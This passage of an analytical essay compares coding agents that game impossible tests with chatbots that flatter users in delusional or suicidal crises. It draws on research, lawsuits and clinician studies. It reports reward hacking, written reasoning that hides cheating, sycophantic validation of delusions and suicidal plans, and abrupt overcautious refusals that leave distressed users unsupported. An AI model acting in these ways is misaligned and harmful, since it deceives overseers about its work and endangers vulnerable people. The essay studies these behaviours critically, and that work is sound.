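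Even this figure overestimates how often the model admits to doing wrong. The filter accepted any sentence that proposed, planned or carried out the hack, whether or not the model showed any sign of thinking it wrong. "I'll keep a counter so that the second call returns the other value" would count, though it leaves open whether the model regards this as cheating.

Meek and colleagues also labelled sentences within the cheating runs in which the model declined to cheat, either by settling for an honest failure or by objecting that a trick would not be a proper solution. These sentences are better evidence that the model recognises cheating. In their instructions to the labelling model, Meek and colleagues warn that these agents often change their minds within a sentence or two. An agent may reject the trick, go back to the problem, fail again and then use the trick, much as the agent with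 the cipher did.

An earlier result seems to contradict this. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answer. When a hint changed their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a model in six artificial settings where picking a hinted wrong answer earned full marks. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

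The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks do. Following a hint takes no planning, since the model only has to pick a letter. Making a function give two answers to the same input takes some design work, which shows up in the model's reasoning. If so, coding agents are open about their cheats mainly because the cheats are difficult, and candour has little to do with it. The five runs without a labelled sentence suggest that the cheat does not always appear in the reasoning, even on a long coding task. Other researchers have steered a model's internal states so that it cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm.

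This weakens the contrast the critics draw. Telling a despairing person that they are right takes no more planning than picking a letter. Even if a reasoning model recognised that it was doing harm, the Anthropic result suggests that its written reasoning might well leave out that recognition.

### Why an admission does not settle the motive

An agent that writes, "To get a higher reward, I should special-case this input," may want the reward for its own sake. It may instead be trying to finish the task as it understands it and treating reward as the sign that it has finished. Or it may have read a great deal about how developers train models and picked up the vocabulary. The words and the code would be the same in all three cases, so a mention of reward in the reasoning does not reveal the agent's motive. To identify the motive, researchers have to create situations in which the different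 motives would lead to different actions.

Meek and colleagues did something similar by adding a page of integrity principles to the prompt, with instructions to report impossible tests and to check the approach against the principles before writing any code. Without the page, the model cheated in 27 per cent of 60 runs on their test tasks. With it, cheating fell to 2 per cent and honest submissions rose from 60 to 78 per cent. The model still solved about as many of the ordinary versions of the problems.

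When instructed to check, the model could tell a trick from a solution, and it then mostly avoided the trick. A model set on a high score regardless of what anyone wanted would probably not have changed so much. But when the researchers added a sentence from the "task owner" saying that the only goal was to pass the tests and that conflicting rules did not apply, most of the improvement disappeared. The model seems to follow the latest sign of what somebody wants rather than a settled intention to cheat. If that is right, this coding agent is more like a sycophantic chatbot than its written plans suggest, although the evidence comes from one model on 30 tasks.

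Recognition may also show up in a model's internal state, which at each word is a long list of numbers. Meek and colleagues averaged this state over sentences heading towards a hack, and separately over sentences declining one. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which they could measure or push the model along. When they used a technique that translates internal states into words, the hacking end of the direction gave "disguised", "trick", "sinister" and "cunning".

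They then had the model write short stories in which a character faces an awkward question, such as whether a broken stereo worked before he posted it. Without any push, the character lied in a third of the stories. A strong push towards hacking raised this to 56 per cent, and an equally strong push the other way lowered it to 27 per cent. The state that accompanies cheating on code therefore seems to be related to dishonesty in general, as one would expect if the model in some sense recognises what it is doing.

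The direction comes from sentences that often discuss tricks openly, so the words may only echo the text. Finding the same state in runs where the reasoning never mentions a hack would be stronger evidence. Meek and colleagues found that activity along the direction tended to rise before the first cheating edit, but they averaged this over 40 runs and did not separate out those with no mention of a hack.

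### The argument that chatbots know better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that chatbots validate delusions even though they seem to know that they shouldn't. ChatGPT and Claude readily agree that they should not drive people towards psychosis and can describe how to avoid it. Yet when a conversation drifts towards grandiose ideas and impossible technology, ChatGPT tells users that they are brilliant and escalates with them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI can understand which actions are good without being moved to do them.

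One argument uses an imagined man called John, who agrees that it is bad to inflame psychosis and that calling a pre-psychotic person a genius with important secrets is likely to do so. But he flatters his own pre-psychotic friends in exactly this way. On this argument, nobody should give John a great deal of power, whatever the reason for his behaviour and however much he helps other people.

One striking example is Allan Brooks, a father in Ontario. *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, from McGill's Office for Science and Society, reports that he had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT to help explain pi to his son. Over the next few weeks, it told him that he was a genius on the verge of a breakthrough and convinced him that he had uncovered a threat to the security of financial institutions. He slept and ate badly, and contacted Canadian security agencies to warn them.

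Brooks got out of his delusion partly by describing his supposed discovery to a second chatbot, which quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. New York Times journalists then tested whether the second chatbot could be led to endorse baseless claims too, and it did.

This is convincing evidence that the model knows the rules, but much weaker evidence that it recognises when it is breaking them. The second chatbot recognised a delusion when it came to the story fresh, but we can't infer from that what the first one registered while it was helping to build the delusion. The journalists' test counts against a simple reading of "knows better", because the same chatbot, with the same knowledge of the rules, saw through the delusion in one conversation and fed delusion in another. It may have stopped recognising the problem, or it may have recognised it and carried on regardless. The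 published account of the case contains no admission of this.

The example of John has the same gap. Readers will assume that John can see that his friends are close to psychosis. If he can't, he knows that flattery is dangerous for certain people but fails to notice that he is talking to one, which makes him careless rather than uncaring. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a careless John should not have power either, so their practical conclusion still stands. I grant that, but a careless John is not much like an agent that writes "cheats" and submits its work anyway.

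The Carrier logs are better evidence for their side. According to the family's lawyers, GPT-4o suggested crisis lines and refused to help her die. If so, it had probably recognised that she was at risk. The logs do not show whether it also recognised that agreeing with her about crisis lines would do harm. It may have produced both the phone number and the agreement as forms of support.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that OpenAI tried to stop the flattery and could not. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI's hidden instructions to ChatGPT were to match the user's vibe and tone. By 28 April, they were to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Most of the delusion cases Yudkowsky and Soares collect happened well after that.

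Written rules worked far better on Meek and colleagues' coding tasks than the instruction about flattery did in ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the coding model had two contradictory tests in front of it and could easily tell when its rules applied, while ChatGPT would have had to notice which of its warm remarks were flattery. Retraining seems to have reduced sycophancy more than the new instructions did. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6 per cent of the time on prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent.

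### Open and hidden signs of delusion

If chatbots often fail to recognise a crisis, they should do worse when the signs are subtle. Josh Au Yeung and colleagues tested this in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), using 16 scenarios of 12 turns each that a clinician wrote and checked. In the first three turns, the user expresses loneliness, curiosity or anxiety. Over the next three, the user starts to make delusional connections and seeks confirmation. The beliefs then harden, and the chatbot becomes the user's only confidant. In the last three turns, the user proposes to act on the beliefs and asks, directly or indirectly, for help.

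The 16 scenarios came in pairs, with an explicit version in which the user states the delusion and the harmful intention, and an implicit version in which the user hides both behind requests that look reasonable on their own. The researchers ran all the scenarios on eight models, for 1,536 turns in total. They assessed whether each model confirmed the delusion, helped with the harmful plan, and tried to steer the user towards safety.

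Clegg reports in *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, that every model reinforced delusions to some degree. The models often failed to challenge delusions, refuse harmful requests or offer help, especially in the subtler scenarios. On all three measures, Claude 4 did best and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst.

The gap between the two versions partly supports the critics. A model that recognised every crisis but was indifferent should do about as badly when the signs are open as when they are hidden. Some of what looks like indifference is therefore probably a failure to notice.

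But two other explanations would produce the same gap. A model might have learned to respond to particular words, such as "suicide", without recognising much about the person's state. Or it might recognise the danger in an implicit scenario but take advantage of the harmless wording to answer the literal question, just as the agent with the cipher relied on the absence of a prohibition. The scores measure only the replies, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

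At least one model can recognise the danger in the subtle versions from the hidden signs alone. In April 2026, the McGill Office for Science and Society repeated one implicit scenario with the original prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke off, told the user not to act on the plan, and asked whether there was one person they could call in the next few minutes. Gemini 3, in its fast mode, kept helping, and gave advice on placing the camera when the tester added a message about recording a "final moment". This was one conversation with each model, so it is little evidence of how often either would fail.

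The coding studies have no close equivalent to the implicit scenarios, in which the user only hints at the delusion. A coding agent given contradictory tests can read them and see its legitimate program fail, so its position is much like that of a chatbot whose user has stated the delusion outright. Comparing the coding agents' admissions with everything chatbots miss, including the subtle cases, therefore exaggerates the difference between the two behaviours.

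### When a different program notices

Lawsuits sometimes offer another kind of evidence that a chatbot knew it was doing wrong. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, while the conversations went on. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

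The flags are not evidence that GPT-4o recognised he was in danger. A moderation system of this kind is a classifier, a separate program that reads a message and estimates how likely it is to belong to a category such as self-harm. The model that writes the reply does not receive that estimate unless the developer passes it on. If the parents' figures are right, the signs were clear enough for software to detect and OpenAI had that information in its systems, which matters a great deal to a case about what the company knew and did.

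The replies are better evidence. If ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help, as OpenAI says in its defence, then the model talking to him had responded to the danger. This also supports the view that the chatbot recognised the situation during the conversations in which, his parents allege, it harmed him.

### Crisis cases without written reasoning

GPT-4o wrote no reasoning before it replied to Alice Carrier or Adam Raine. All the coding evidence above comes from models that write reasoning, and in Meek and colleagues' runs they wrote a great deal of it, over as many as 120 turns. So anyone who says that coding agents confess and chatbots do not is comparing two types of model as well as two types of behaviour. A model that wrote no reasoning would have left no confession if it had produced the fake numeral converter.

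A fairer comparison would use the reasoning that models write in crisis conversations, and a little of this material exists. In conversations from August 2025, Grok 4 played users who became increasingly deluded over 12 messages, and some of the models that answered wrote out their reasoning before replying.

One user believed she had found a pattern in the prime numbers that explained everything, and proposed selling the family home to pay for her research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier told her that it was with her completely. Its reasoning now described her belief as possibly delusional and the sale as the immediate threat, and included a plan to stop validating the theory and address the consequences. In its reply, the model argued firmly against selling the house but still praised the theory as elegant.

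Other models reasoned differently. DeepSeek's R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to ground a user in scientific rigour, but it opened its reply by calling the user's equation plausible, then listed things to check. When a user planned to go to Alaska to escape limits on human consciousness, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b immediately began planning, in its reasoning, a checklist of signs that the escape was working. It expressed no concern in that passage.

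Gemini's reply is the closest in these conversations to the agent with the cipher, because its reasoning treated the belief as possibly delusional and the reply kept affirming it. R1 seems to have recognised part of the problem, and gpt-oss-20b seems to have recognised none of it at that point. These are single passages from simulated conversations, and only a summary of Gemini's reasoning is public. They are still enough to show that a model can validate a user in crisis after noticing a problem, and that in other cases it may not have noticed one.

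A better test would run the same reasoning model on impossible coding tasks and on simulated crises. It would select transcripts by what the model did, so that the sample did not favour cases with frank reasoning. If the model often wrote in its reasoning, before validating a user, that the user seemed deluded and would be pleased by agreement, most of the difference the critics claim would disappear. If its reasoning showed plenty of recognition in coding tasks and none in crises, their case would be stronger, though the Anthropic result means that a lack of recognition in the reasoning could never settle the question.

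Asking the model afterwards would be a poor way to find out whether it knew at the time. Greenblatt reports that coding agents admit unfinished work when asked. But a chatbot that criticises its own earlier reply may only be judging it from the outside, with the rule freshly in mind, as the second chatbot judged Allan Brooks's discovery.

Such a study would also not show that one disposition causes both behaviours. A model could have learned to seek approval in both settings but be aware of this only in code, where cheating takes planning. It could equally have learned two separate habits and be aware of both.

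The researchers would also have trouble labelling the crisis transcripts. Meek and colleagues could give their labelling model a list of what counts as a hack, such as storing the expected outputs or editing the tests. But nobody could decide whether Gemini did wrong by calling the theory elegant while arguing against the sale without first saying what it should have told her. Bluntly contradicting the theory might have been more honest, but it might also have ended the conversation with the house still for sale.

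## In a crisis, who decides what a good answer would have been?

A real person in the position of Gemini's simulated user, who has a theory about prime numbers and plans to sell a house, would probably want the model to support the sale. Her husband would want it to talk her out of selling. A psychiatrist might care most about keeping her in the conversation, and Google might care most about keeping her as a customer and avoiding lawsuits. The Roman-numeral converter causes no such conflict, because the programmer, the agent's developer and the test writer all want VII to come out as 7.

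Critics of the one-mechanism view can also argue that it only makes sense to call an answer reward hacking when somebody can say what the task was.

### Who wants what

| Party | Wants from a coding task | May want from a conversation in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The user now | Working code | Relief, company, agreement, sometimes help with a plan |
| The same user later | Working code | To have heard an objection, or to have had someone listen |
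| The family | Usually nothing | The person's safety, and a warning |
| The developer | Working code and a returning customer | A safe user, a returning customer, no lawsuit |
| The professional (test author or clinician) | Code that meets the specification | Safety and contact with human help |

Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected 53 first-hand accounts of using chatbots in a crisis and found that people turned to them because they could not get professional care or feared burdening others. The 16 mental health experts interviewed for the study, however, considered contact with other people essential in managing a crisis. A chatbot that follows the experts' advice will therefore push some users towards the contact they were trying to avoid.

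Users can also change their minds about what a good answer was. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed people whose chatbots had declined to continue a conversation. One man had felt that he was losing a friend, but later thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help and wished he had listened earlier. But a woman who relied on a chatbot for company while managing a disability still objected to suggestions that she call a crisis line, because the line might check her location or send the police. So we can't assume that users will later side with the clinicians.

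The company has commercial reasons to favor what the user wants in the moment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a more muted tone, users protested, and the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours, according to *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The center argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue.

In a crisis, the person who approves the answer is also the person it harms. A programmer who accepts the fake converter is harmed too, but the mistake doesn't impair their judgment, and they will discover it when they see the first wrong numeral. A crisis can distort the judgment a user needs to reject a bad answer, and an answer that affirms hopelessness may distort it further. A user who dies cannot reconsider their approval later.

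### Sun's argument about GPT-4o

On jasmi.news, technology writer Jasmine Sun uses conflicts of this kind to explain the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Sun starts from former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano's definition that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, then asks which person this should be. Sun argues that in practice it is usually the developer, which has to satisfy users, investors and regulators as well as its own safety staff.

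Sun concludes that sycophancy is an alignment problem, "but not at the model level". OpenAI could make GPT-4o less obsequious, and eventually did. Sun locates the misalignment between the company's safety interests and its product goals, and between what people say they want from AI and the answers they give a thumbs-up. Social media companies had already built their feeds this way, showing people more of whatever they clicked on.

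If Sun is right, the fake converter and GPT-4o's flattery went wrong for different reasons. The converter serves nobody, whereas the flattery served OpenAI's interest in growth and users' wish for approval, but worked against other things they both wanted. Better techniques for controlling models would help with the converter, but a company with perfect control over its model could still choose to flatter people.

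Sun argues that the model was not at fault because OpenAI could fix it. OpenAI did withdraw the update, but its instruction to avoid flattery did not end the delusion cases, so the company seems to have had less control than Sun assumes. Commercial choices also affect coding agents. A developer that scores code with a few cheap tests instead of paying engineers to read it has put its own costs ahead of what customers want, but that is no reason to deny that the agent games the tests.

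Sun borrows an analogy from the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra that also fits the one-mechanism view fairly well. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion dollars and has to hire an adult to manage everything. Some applicants are saints, some are schemers who would steal the money, and some are sycophants who would spend it on sweets to keep the child happy. A sycophant gets the job because the child is bad at interviewing, but still has the habit of pleasing once hired. The child enjoys the sweets and is worse off for them, much like a user who approves a harmful answer.

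### Affirming a feeling, a belief or a plan

Agreeing on whose interests should come first would not settle what the chatbot should say. Telling it never to validate anyone would be a mistake. A message from someone in distress usually expresses a feeling, often a belief that explains the feeling, and sometimes a plan. A reply can affirm the feeling without affirming the belief or the plan.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example of the kind of reply the company wants. A frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model takes the fear seriously, tells the user that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. If the user had proposed to confront a pilot, the reply would also have had to address that plan.

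Therapists make much the same distinction. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy, which *The who and what of validation* calls the gold-standard treatment for borderline personality disorder and suicidal behaviour. Its therapists constantly validate patients, communicating that their responses make sense in the context of their lives. According to *Defining pain-validation*, Linehan likened this to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychologist Carl Rogers expected of therapists.

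Linehan described six levels of validation. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, adapts them into a scale for scoring replies. At the lowest level, the companion is merely present. At successively higher levels, it reflects the person's emotion accurately, puts into words what they left unsaid, and shows that their reaction makes sense given their situation and that other people would share it. At the top, it responds with "radical genuineness", as one person would to another. None of these levels requires anyone to accept a false belief or help with a dangerous plan.

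Linehan's therapists also teach patients a skill called "check the facts". *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* gives the example of a patient who reasons that because she is angry, the other person must have done something wrong. A therapist can accept her anger as real and understandable and still help her find out whether the other person did anything wrong. In this therapy, validation prepares the patient for change, so a therapist who only validated would leave out half of the treatment.

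Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, seems at first to disagree with Linehan, whose therapists use validation with severely ill people, including suicidal ones. In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he and two other psychiatrists write that validation by chatbots can help people with milder problems but can be "extremely dangerous" for people with severe ones. For patients with dangerous thoughts, they recommend reality testing, in which the patient checks a belief against the evidence.

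The two positions are compatible, because Frances and colleagues use the word "validation" differently. They describe chatbots that constantly validate, mirror and compliment users to keep them engaged, and the reality testing they recommend is close to checking the facts. Their article is a commentary that relies mostly on press reports for its cases of harm, but their warning fits Linehan's method, in which validation without an effort at change would be incomplete. Their advice is harder for a chatbot to follow than for a psychiatrist, because it depends on knowing how ill the person is.

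It can be impossible to tell from one sentence which kind of validation it is. Adam Raine's parents allege that when he said he felt life was meaningless, ChatGPT told him that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". A therapist trained by Linehan might also tell a patient that hopelessness made sense, but would then work to change it. A reader needs the rest of the conversation to judge the sentence, whereas a programmer can judge the fake converter from its three lines.

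Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured how closely soothing users and agreeing with them are linked. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored every reply for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but compared with having no role, the friend role increased endorsement and the therapist role reduced it.

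Lay readers often missed the difference. Two clinically trained raters both marked 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of them (60 per cent). The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They were reading replies to other people's troubles, and only the first reply to each post. But if users in distress also miss endorsements, some of them approve a reply without noticing that it has taken their side, which brings their approval closer to a test suite's pass than the critics allow.

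### How far clinicians agree

One option is to let clinicians decide. OpenAI did something like this for its October 2025 update of GPT-5. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour and had outside experts review them. Psychiatrists and psychologists then rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

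Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If clinicians rated half of replies undesirable, two people rating at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so 71 to 77 per cent is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. OpenAI had chosen hard conversations, so clinicians would probably agree more often about ordinary ones. Even so, an automated verifier whose verdict changed on a quarter of its runs would be too unreliable to test a numeral converter.

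Psychiatrists disagreed more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three of them practised with a shared set of scales for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies by four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm. The researchers measured reliability as the share of variation in the ratings that came from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most, and they disagreed least on replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

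In interviews, the psychiatrists said they looked for different things. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. On the scale for how well replies respected the limits of an AI's role, the third psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of them a 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that the safety-focused psychiatrist scored 4, the third scored 163 at 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right, and a reward model trained on such averages would learn a standard that neither holds.

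The study probably makes the disagreement look worse than it is. The average spread between ratings was about 0.60 points for replies about suicide and 0.46 for ADHD, which is not large on a five-point scale. This kind of reliability score also falls when the replies are much alike, so four competent chatbots could produce a low score even if the psychiatrists broadly agreed. But the psychiatrists did disagree about disclaimers, and more practice with the scales would not have settled that.

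Professionals also have no agreed response for when a user rejects a crisis line, as happens in the Carrier logs. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times.

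Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after being refused. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals out of 10, so it almost always stopped after the first, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

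It is difficult to say whether the four Claude models or Gemini 3.7 Flash did better. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini kept repeating the referral, but once the user changed the subject it asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. Suicide-prevention courses teach lay people to find out why a person won't accept help, but hardly any chatbot did this. Of 8,818 replies urging outside help, 173 asked about obstacles. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that companies may add to their apps, so the apps may behave differently.

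### Suicide is hard to predict

When experts disagree about a reply to someone in crisis, checking whether the person later came to harm doesn't work well as a test, because suicide is too rare and too hard to predict. A programmer who doubts a Roman numeral converter can simply run it on VII and see whether it returns 7.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. They concluded that the algorithms did no better than traditional risk questionnaires and were too inaccurate to use for screening patients or allocating treatment. Of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide, the algorithms had classed more than half as low risk.

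Because suicide is rare, algorithms also often flag people who will not die by it. In the review, about 2 in 100 people die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. Suppose an algorithm is ten times as likely to flag someone who will die by suicide as someone who won't, which is slightly better than the typical algorithm in the review. The odds of 2 to 98 become 20 to 98, so only 17 per cent of the people it flags will die by suicide. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 1 in 10,000, the figure falls to 0.1 per cent.

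Asking people directly whether they are suicidal doesn't solve the problem. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a literature review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Techdirt uses this to argue that anyone who blames a chatbot for a death claims to understand suicide better than psychiatrists do. It accepts that a chatbot can make a crisis worse by "validating" someone's helplessness, but considers that very different from causing the death.

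Poor prediction makes it hard to grade a reply by its outcome, but it doesn't excuse a bad reply. The algorithms in the review worked largely from health records, while users often tell a chatbot directly that they want to die. Good care doesn't depend on prediction either. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of everyone who goes to hospital for self-harm, treating the risks that can be changed and providing proven aftercare, without first sorting patients into high and low risk.

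### The cost of caution

Nobody can reliably tell who is in danger, but a company that treated every worrying message as an emergency would also do harm. One man told Tang and colleagues about mentioning to a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt unsupported and began to wonder what would happen to his information. A mental health professional in the study warned that a hopeless person would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

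Tang and colleagues also surveyed 21 professionals and 32 users about examples of refusals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, professionals rated the refusals 4.07 on average and users 3.64, so neither group found them very helpful. The gap between the groups may not be reliable, because the groups were small and the examples came from news stories and Reddit threads that were mostly negative.

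Young people who injure themselves had similar complaints. One participant in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* said that therapy chatbots would not continue a conversation about self-injury, although "sometimes I need to talk about it". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that abrupt refusals intended to prevent physical harm can cause psychological harm, which may then make physical harm more likely. The evidence for that last step is users' accounts and reasoning, and nobody seems to have measured it.

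A coding agent that can't write the converter can honestly report that it failed, and the programmer loses a few minutes. A chatbot talking to a user in crisis has no equivalent option, because declining to answer is itself a response and sometimes harms the user.

### What clinicians do agree on

Defenders of the one-mechanism view can reply that the critics have chosen disputed cases. No clinician thinks a chatbot should endorse a plan to die. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers and warmth did not dispute this, and none of their three outlooks would permit it.

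Clinicians can also agree on less extreme cases when they share a standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians independently rate each of 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. The clinicians used a detailed form to judge five aspects of safety. Agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three gave the same rating in about three-quarters of the 450 judgments. The faults the form classed as potentially very harmful included discouraging human support and "over-validating" in ways that may cause or reinforce harm.

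All the raters worked for Spring Health, the company whose staff led the development of the form, and they trained together. Their agreement shows that professionals can apply a common standard consistently, but they might have written different standards on their own. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) gives some independent support for a common minimum. It lists five things clinicians would expect in any reply to a high-risk message. The chatbot should name the danger, show concern, encourage the person to reach out, give a specific source of help and invite them to keep talking. A reply that endorses a plan to die fails this standard, and so does an abrupt refusal.

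Coding tasks are also less clear than the fake converter makes them seem. Clockmakers often write four as IIII, and a programmer who asks for a Roman numeral converter may not have thought about whether it should accept that. A programmer under pressure may want a quick fix today and regret it in six months when somebody has to maintain the code, so a user's present and later interests can conflict in coding too. A manager, a customer and the engineer who inherits the program may also disagree about what good code is.

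These disagreements don't change the verdict on the fake converter, because everyone involved would reject a program that fails on VII. Disagreements about disclaimers and repeated referrals likewise don't change the verdict on a reply that endorses a plan to die. In the clearest cases of both behaviours, people agree on the standard and the model fails to meet it.

The two behaviours still differ in less clear cases. Wang and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires an answer to have a true worth apart from its score. Clinicians, families and companies would all judge a reply that endorses a plan to die nearly worthless, whatever its score. But the worth of a reply that stops mentioning crisis lines after the person's second refusal depends on which psychiatrist judges it. If one would reward that reply and another would mark it down, a model that learns to give it has learned one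 side of a professional dispute, and calling this reward hacking assumes that the other side is right. The critics therefore have good reason to object to treating every sycophantic or overly gentle reply to a distressed person as gaming.

Unclear coding tasks are also easier to settle than unclear crisis conversations. An agent that is unsure what a task requires can ask the programmer, whose answer decides the matter. A chatbot can ask a despairing user what they meant, and often should. But if it asks whether to stop suggesting a crisis line, the user's answer doesn't settle the question in the same way, because their judgment is in doubt.

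## Is validation trained in, or does it grow during the conversation?

A chatbot may drop its advice when a despairing user rejects it. On the one-mechanism view, it does so because people's ratings taught the model that giving way is rewarded. But a model could give way without having learned to seek approval. It may put too much weight on whatever users tell it. It may be imitating the way people agree with one another online, a habit it would have picked up before RLHF. Or a long, emotional conversation may move it away from the behaviour its developers wanted. If one of these is the main cause, crisis validation has much less in common with gaming tests.

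None of these explanations requires the model itself to change during a conversation. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they stay fixed as it talks. But the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so validation can still grow as the conversation gets longer.

### Too much weight on what the user says

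In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Itai Shapira, Myra Cheng and Hadas Orgad argue that over-weighting helps explain sycophancy. Shapira and Cheng had each led work on how people's preference for agreement encourages sycophancy, so they are refining that explanation more than rejecting it. In-context updating means changing an answer because of information in the conversation, which a model usually should do.

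The researchers tested four models (two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice exam questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model rated most plausible, then counted how often the tested model switched to it.

The researchers first varied the source of the wrong answer: the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. The credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, though the user had more influence than the friend. Models also followed a source more often when the researchers described it as more accurate (20, 50 or 90 per cent). A wrong answer from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models were nearly as easily swayed when the user reported that the tool had given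 that answer. A wish to please the user would not explain why a model abandons a correct answer because a textbook contradicts it.

Next, the researchers tested prompts in which the user disagreed with another source. A prompt might state that a professor says B and that the user believes D, when both are wrong. Models that changed their answer sided more often with whichever source seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

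The third experiment varied the audience. In some prompts, the model was told that the user would see its answer and might respond. In others, it was told that only an independent grader would ever see the answer. In both cases, it was told that only correctness counted. The user's mistaken belief shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. To make sure the models had not ignored the instructions, the researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information in a game where it affected the points.

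This is good evidence against the idea that the model works out, in each reply, whose approval is at stake. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit, which would persist even when nobody is watching. The experiment also doesn't explain why the model gives more weight to an unsupported claim from the user than to one from the user's friend.

Opus 5 was less swayed by users partly because it resisted correction. In a further comparison, half the questions were ones that the model had got wrong, and the added sentence endorsed the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to users also made them follow other sources less.

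To find out whether the two behaviours share internal mechanisms, the researchers used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights they could inspect and alter. They wanted to find weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. They estimated the effect of removing each weight w as −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sycophantic answer and ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast ℓ changes with w. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the estimate is 0.1, meaning that removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer about 10 per cent less likely.

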